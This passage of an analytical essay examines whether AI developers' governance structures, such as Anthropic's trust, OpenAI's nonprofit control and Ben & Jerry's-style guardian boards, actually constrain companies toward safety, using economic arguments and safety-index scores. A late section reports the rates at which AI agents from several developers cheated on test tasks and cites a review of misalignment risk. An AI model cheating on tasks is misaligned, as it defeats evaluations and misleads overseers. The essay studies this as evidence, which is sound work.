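Supporters usually regard these structures as constraints. A guardian who owns no shares can refuse a dangerous release, so managers drop plans he would reject, and the company behaves differently even in years when he refuses nothing. This would be hard to believe if a plan went ahead even though guardians openly opposed it and had the votes to stop it.

A structure may also be a commitment device. Founders who want to see their values realised may doubt that they will turn down $10 billion five years from now, so they give other people the power to turn it down for them. But if the founders can easily remove those people once the money is on offer, and do so, the structure never bound them.

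Or the structure may be a signal. Staff and customers can't easily see how careful a company is, but they can read about its board. Weiss suggests that such structures may be better understood as public relations instruments, which advertise a commitment to safety rather than enforce it. How much anyone can learn from the advertisement depends on what it costs. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $100 million to any company:

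| | Cost to a cautious company | Cost to a reckless company | Who adopts it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardians who block dangerous releases | $20 million | $150 million | Only the cautious company |
| Guardians who never block anything | $1 million | $1 million | Both |

Guardians who block releases hinder a reckless company more than a careful one, because the reckless company has more releases worth blocking. If they would never block anything, a reckless company can adopt them as easily as a careful one, and a job applicant learns nothing from their presence. So a structure is a reliable signal only if it would sometimes constrain the company. It could then make a company safer even in years when the guardians do nothing, by attracting engineers who test models properly. But it would be a poor signal if staff and customers did not react when a company gained or lost its structure.

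xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded in 2023, is an awkward case for both the signal and the commitment reading. It began as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change became widely known only through that report, so the status can't have mattered much to staff or customers. Nor did it bind Musk, since the company could drop it so easily.

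The least flattering reading is that a structure keeps founders in power, and that they use the mission to persuade investors to accept it. Anthropic fits this reading well, since its founders hold 50.1% of the votes and probably have a say over the trust's fourth director. The reading would fit badly if founders gave guardians a power that worked against the founders, lost an important dispute and accepted the result.

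All four readings could be partly true of the same company. Founders may sincerely want to be bound, enjoy the good publicity and also make sure that nobody can dismiss them.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments over time. Their theory gives a reason why a company with good intentions might need protection from its shareholders, even those who care about the harm it does. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a Harvard Law Review chapter, sets out their reasoning.

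Suppose a careful company's shares trade at $50, and a bidder who would run it recklessly offers $55. An investor with 100 shares gains $500 by selling. She would give up $5,000 to keep the company careful if the decision were hers alone. But if her shares have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the outcome, keeping them is worth just $5 to her on average, so she sells. If the other shareholders are in the same position, the bidder gets the company, even though each of them would have paid to prevent it.

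Directors can foresee this and may adopt the reckless policy themselves, before any bidder appears, to keep their jobs. Hart and Zingales add that directors tend to believe they have a duty to maximise the value of the shares, so a company can drift towards such a policy even without a credible bidder.

Hart and Zingales's remedies include commitments in the charter, shares with unequal votes, and boards like those of charitable foundations. All of these shift power from scattered shareholders to the board or a controlling owner. Anthropic's founders have done roughly what Hart and Zingales recommend, but founders who wanted only to stay in charge would have done the same. We therefore can't tell from the extra votes alone whether they are a commitment device or a way for the founders to keep control.

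The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. When it was published, both companies were private and did not have many small shareholders. The danger came instead from what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and are very hard to replace.

Employees usually have reason to prefer caution because they want the company to survive, but owning shares can change that. Suppose a risky release has a 60% chance of doubling the company's value and a 40% chance of destroying it. An employee with only a salary gains nothing if the release succeeds and has a 40% chance of losing her job. A colleague with $5 million in shares may well favour the release, because it would raise their expected value to $6 million.

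OpenAI's staff had a great deal to lose in November 2023. Investors had valued the company at $29 billion earlier that year, and a share sale that closed in February 2024 valued it at $80 billion. During the crisis, some investors considered writing their stakes down to zero. OpenAI also depended heavily on Microsoft. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

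The chapter presents its explanation of why the staff acted as they did as speculation. They may have trusted Altman, or thought the directors had behaved badly. It would help to know whether employees with large shareholdings were quicker to threaten to leave than those with small ones.

Paying people differently might weaken the incentive. Staff could receive more shares if the company meets safety targets over, say, three years. But somebody has to measure safety, and a board that has already drifted is the wrong body to do it. According to the chapter, an outside referee like Anthropic's trust would be the most trustworthy. Some dangers would also take much longer than three years to appear. The company could also borrow money on terms that turn the debt into shares if it abandons its mission. The new shares would dilute everyone else's holdings, so staff and investors would have a reason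 to defend the mission. However, it would be difficult to find enough people willing to lend on those terms.

Anthropic now faces both problems, because it has public shareholders as well as powerful staff and suppliers. The founders hold a majority of the votes, which should let them defeat a hostile bidder but wouldn't stop engineers from leaving.

### Power without votes

Weiss applies a similar argument to investors and founders. Venture capital funds rarely give a start-up all the money it needs at once. Suppose a company spends $1 billion every three months and has $2 billion left. It needs more money within six months, and if its existing investors refuse, others will wonder why. The existing investors can therefore demand an earlier release even if they have no votes on the board. An irreplaceable founder has similar leverage.

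Guardians may give in to such demands even if they care only about the public. If they think the company does more good than its rivals, they may accept some recklessness to keep it from going bankrupt.

Anthropic has been less exposed to this pressure since its listing. But it will need a lot of revenue to pay for its computing contracts with Google and Amazon, so delaying a model would be expensive.

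Weiss also separates conflicts of interest from lack of competence. A trustee with no shares has no money to gain from a reckless decision, but she probably knows less about the model than the people who built it. Replacing a director who has a financial interest with such a trustee won't help if the company releases something dangerous because nobody spotted the problem.

Limits on profit, such as those OpenAI used until 2025, could even encourage a company to release a model before it is safe. Suppose an investor's return is capped at $100 million. Releasing the model now would certainly earn him that amount. Spending another year making it safe would give him an even chance of $300 million or $50 million before the cap. The cap reduces the average value of waiting from $175 million to $75 million, so he can expect to earn more if the company releases the model now.

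| | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average return without a limit | $100 million | $175 million |
| Average return with a limit of $100 million | $100 million | $75 million |

An investor who would prefer to wait because safety might bring large returns could want the release now if his returns were limited, since he would bear the risk of waiting and get none of the extra reward. The limit may not affect large technology companies at all, because they often invest to get early access to technology or to sell their own services.

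Unusual structures may also put investors off. Between 2013 and 2019, investors made only 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations, while venture capital funds alone made about 50,000 investments in all kinds of companies. Many founders may not have wanted that form, so the difference doesn't measure investors' reluctance. Still, Weiss thinks the costs are too high for most AI start-ups, and he concludes that we have no reliable basis for assuming that a company with such a structure serves the public better.

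That conclusion seems right as a warning to regulators, who might otherwise treat the structure as a substitute for checking what a company does. But formal powers can still be useful. Guardians under pressure from investors would be even weaker without votes, and outside officials used their formal powers over OpenAI effectively in 2025.

### Guardians who do too much

The main concern in Weiss and the Harvard Law Review chapter is that guardians will do too little. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that guardians may also do too much. Outsiders cannot dismiss them, and nobody can reward them for serving the mission well, because the mission is too vague to measure. Guardians may therefore harm both investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

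Their precedent is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever agreed to leave nine of the 11 board seats to directors who would choose their own successors. These directors could protect the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finance and operations.

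For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. According to the directors, the chief executive Unilever had chosen proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and Unilever kept it open after they objected. Then in July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they opposed the sale of its ice cream in the West Bank.

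Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and by Fried and Reiter's account Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream in the same places permanently. The directors had tried to end those sales but made them harder to stop. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses.

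Fried and Reiter put OpenAI's attempt to fire Altman in the same category. About 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave, investors nearly lost everything, and several of the researchers most concerned with safety later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter see Anthropic's failsafe as a way to protect investors from a repeat. Trustees who know that a large majority of stockholders can remove them are less likely to provoke a crisis, but also more likely to do too little.

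Two failures are a small sample, and Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have been safer if its directors had never acted. The failsafe may also protect investors less than it did when Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, because investors probably can't use it without the founders now that Anthropic is listed.

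Ben & Jerry's is nevertheless good evidence against strong endogeneity. Unilever's financial interest would never have produced the July 2021 announcement, and it apparently wouldn't have kept the Waterbury factory open either. The board changed the company's conduct in both cases, but in the dispute over Israel the result was the opposite of what the directors wanted. So showing that a structure affects what a company does doesn't prove that it makes the company safer.

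Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do much for society, because competitors without guardians will take the profitable opportunities that the guarded companies give up. A trust could make Anthropic more careful but still have little effect on how soon someone releases a dangerous model.

### Do developers with guardians behave more safely?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The top mark is 4.3. The earlier scores for five of the developers come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used a somewhat different set of indicators.

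| | Structure | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade for current harms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.64 | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit in control | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Ordinary company | 1.06 | 1.32 | D− |
| xAI | Former benefit corporation | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |

The two developers with mission guardians ranked highest in both years. But the experts also graded each company's structure, so part of the correlation between structure and score comes from the grading itself. Converting the 2026 letter grades back into numbers and leaving out the governance category gives Anthropic about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1 and Google DeepMind 2.0. Anthropic is still ahead, but OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, scores barely higher than Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns.

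The current harms category comes closest to measuring results, since it covers things like performance on safety tests and serious incidents. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C.

The index also rewards openness. Companies could gain credit for answering the institute's survey, and 2026 was the first year xAI didn't answer it. xAI's score almost halved in a year, but losing its benefit status can't easily explain the drop, because that happened more than a year before the first of the two scores.

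DeepMind is a useful comparison because its founders wanted a protective structure and didn't get one. Google bought the company in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought one corporation shouldn't control such powerful technology, and that Google had ended the talks. Comparing DeepMind with Anthropic is a little like comparing players in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment who all voted for a fine, when only some of them got one.

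If the structure were the main cause of safe behaviour, we would expect DeepMind to resemble Meta. But DeepMind scored 0.69 points above Meta and only 0.27 below OpenAI. Their founders' early worries about dangerous AI may explain much of what DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have in common. However, Google didn't refuse at random, and its size, money and reputation could also have made DeepMind more careful.

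The lack of a structure may still have consequences. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives. But it also noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's main protection against such an override is the outside committee that the attorneys general insisted on strengthening.

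### Promises that several companies dropped

We can learn more from a promise that becomes hard to keep. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all made some kind of commitment to pause if their models came too close to certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers found all four had weakened or dropped these commitments. Anthropic, for example, replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did.

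Competition is an obvious common cause. If guardians constrained their companies on this point, we would expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have kept promises that the other two dropped. They did not, which is probably the best evidence so far against the constraint reading. More charitably, the guardians might have agreed to the change because they thought one company's pause would achieve little while everyone else carried on.

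Anthropic has also made at least one expensive decision that looks careful. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. That is reasonable evidence that the company will give up money for other goals. But its management wanted to refuse, so the trust didn't have to overrule anyone. (The index's reviewers were less impressed by some of Anthropic's other military work.)

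### Two models from the same company

Each of these structures came with its own founders, staff and business. Anthropic scored about 1.3 points more than Meta. The structure could explain the whole gap, the founders' values could explain all of it, or each could explain 0.65 points, and all three explanations fit the scores perfectly. Researchers couldn't agree on the effect of the IMF's Article VIII even with data on more than a hundred countries, and five AI developers are too few to settle this harder question.

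Measurements of the models themselves add another difficulty. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker and a report on its results that month by the Chinese financial website East Money give the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
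|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's two models are almost 55 percentage points apart, although they come from the same company with the same owners and directors. Google's structure can't explain that gap, but the models' size, age or training might. The gap therefore weakens the case for crediting the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic, which the first four rows alone would seem to support.

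The gap between Google's own models is larger than the gap between OpenAI's model and xAI's. Google looks nearly as good as Anthropic if we choose Gemini 4 Neon to represent it, but worse than xAI if we choose Gemini 3.8 Flash. A fair comparison would need several models from each developer, matched for size and age.

A model's low cheating rate would mostly reflect the work of engineers. Directors and trustees don't train models, but they may be able to stop the release of one that cheats. To learn what effect the structure had, we would want to know who saw the cheating rate before the release and whether they could have delayed it.

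A developer's clean safety record can also be misleading because it may result from its models' limited capabilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), the independent evaluator METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

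If METR's review is right, a careless company with the same models might also have avoided a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe up to July 2026 is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's safeguards work, and even weaker evidence that the trust does, since the trust could at most have influenced those safeguards. As models become more capable, the safety record will become more informative, but mistakes will also become more dangerous.

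### Which events would tell us more?

An event is informative if it is much more likely under one explanation than under another. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's guardians constrain it. With some invented probabilities, three things that might happen over five years would change that belief as follows:

| What happens | Chance if guardians constrain | Chance if they don't | New belief that they constrain |
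|---|---|---|---|
| The company tests its models carefully | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Guardians never win an open dispute with management | 80% | 99% | 45% |
| Guardians block a profitable release that management wants | 20% | 1% | 95% |

Careful testing is not evidence that an AI developer's structure causes safe behaviour, because cautious founders would test carefully anyway. Five years without a conflict between overseers and management is only slight evidence against the claim, since effective overseers may rarely need to fight. A single decision that hurt the company and went against management's wishes would be stronger evidence for the claim than years of good behaviour, provided the decision was not reversed. The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman was such a decision, but it was reversed.

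Outsiders might never hear of such a decision. Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever kept their disputes private for two decades, and much of what we know about OpenAI came out only because Musk sued. It would help if companies had to disclose, perhaps after a delay, each time guardians objected to a plan and what management did next. That would also reveal plans that managers withdrew before a vote.

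A change of leadership would help to separate a structure's effects from those of its founders. If a less cautious chief executive took over and the company still delayed risky models, the founders' values would be a weaker explanation for the delays, although the staff they had hired might still explain them. If the safeguards disappeared within a year, that would suggest the founders had been responsible for them. At Anthropic, the guardians' position would be clearest once the founders' special voting share was gone.

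How the leader leaves also matters. A founder who plans her retirement can help choose a successor who thinks as she does, so the company may stay the same whatever its structure. A sudden death or illness is closer to exogenous variation, as when Disney's share price jumped after Walt Disney died. Even then, if guardians chose a careful successor, the structure would have affected the company's conduct through that choice.

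Conditions imposed from outside avoid part of the selection problem, because the company didn't choose them. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general is one example. It would be especially informative if the Foundation's safety committee halted a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds allowed, and the company accepted the delay.

A law that applied to every developer would allow a better comparison. Suppose a government required all of them to have an independent committee with the power to delay releases, and some already had one. These figures are invented:

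| | Releases delayed before the law | Releases delayed after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that already had a committee | 10% | 12% | +2 points |
| Developers that had none | 4% | 11% | +7 points |

The rise of 2 points among companies that already had a committee would reflect whatever else had changed, such as more dangerous models. If those changes affected everyone equally, the new committees would account for the other 5 points. The raw difference before the law was 6 points, so most of it would be due to the committees rather than to selection. With only nine or so developers, though, one unusual company could easily distort the result.

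In Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment, a fine worked less well when it was imposed than when participants chose it. A committee might likewise work less well if a government imposes it than if founders choose it, although founders might choose members who seldom object.
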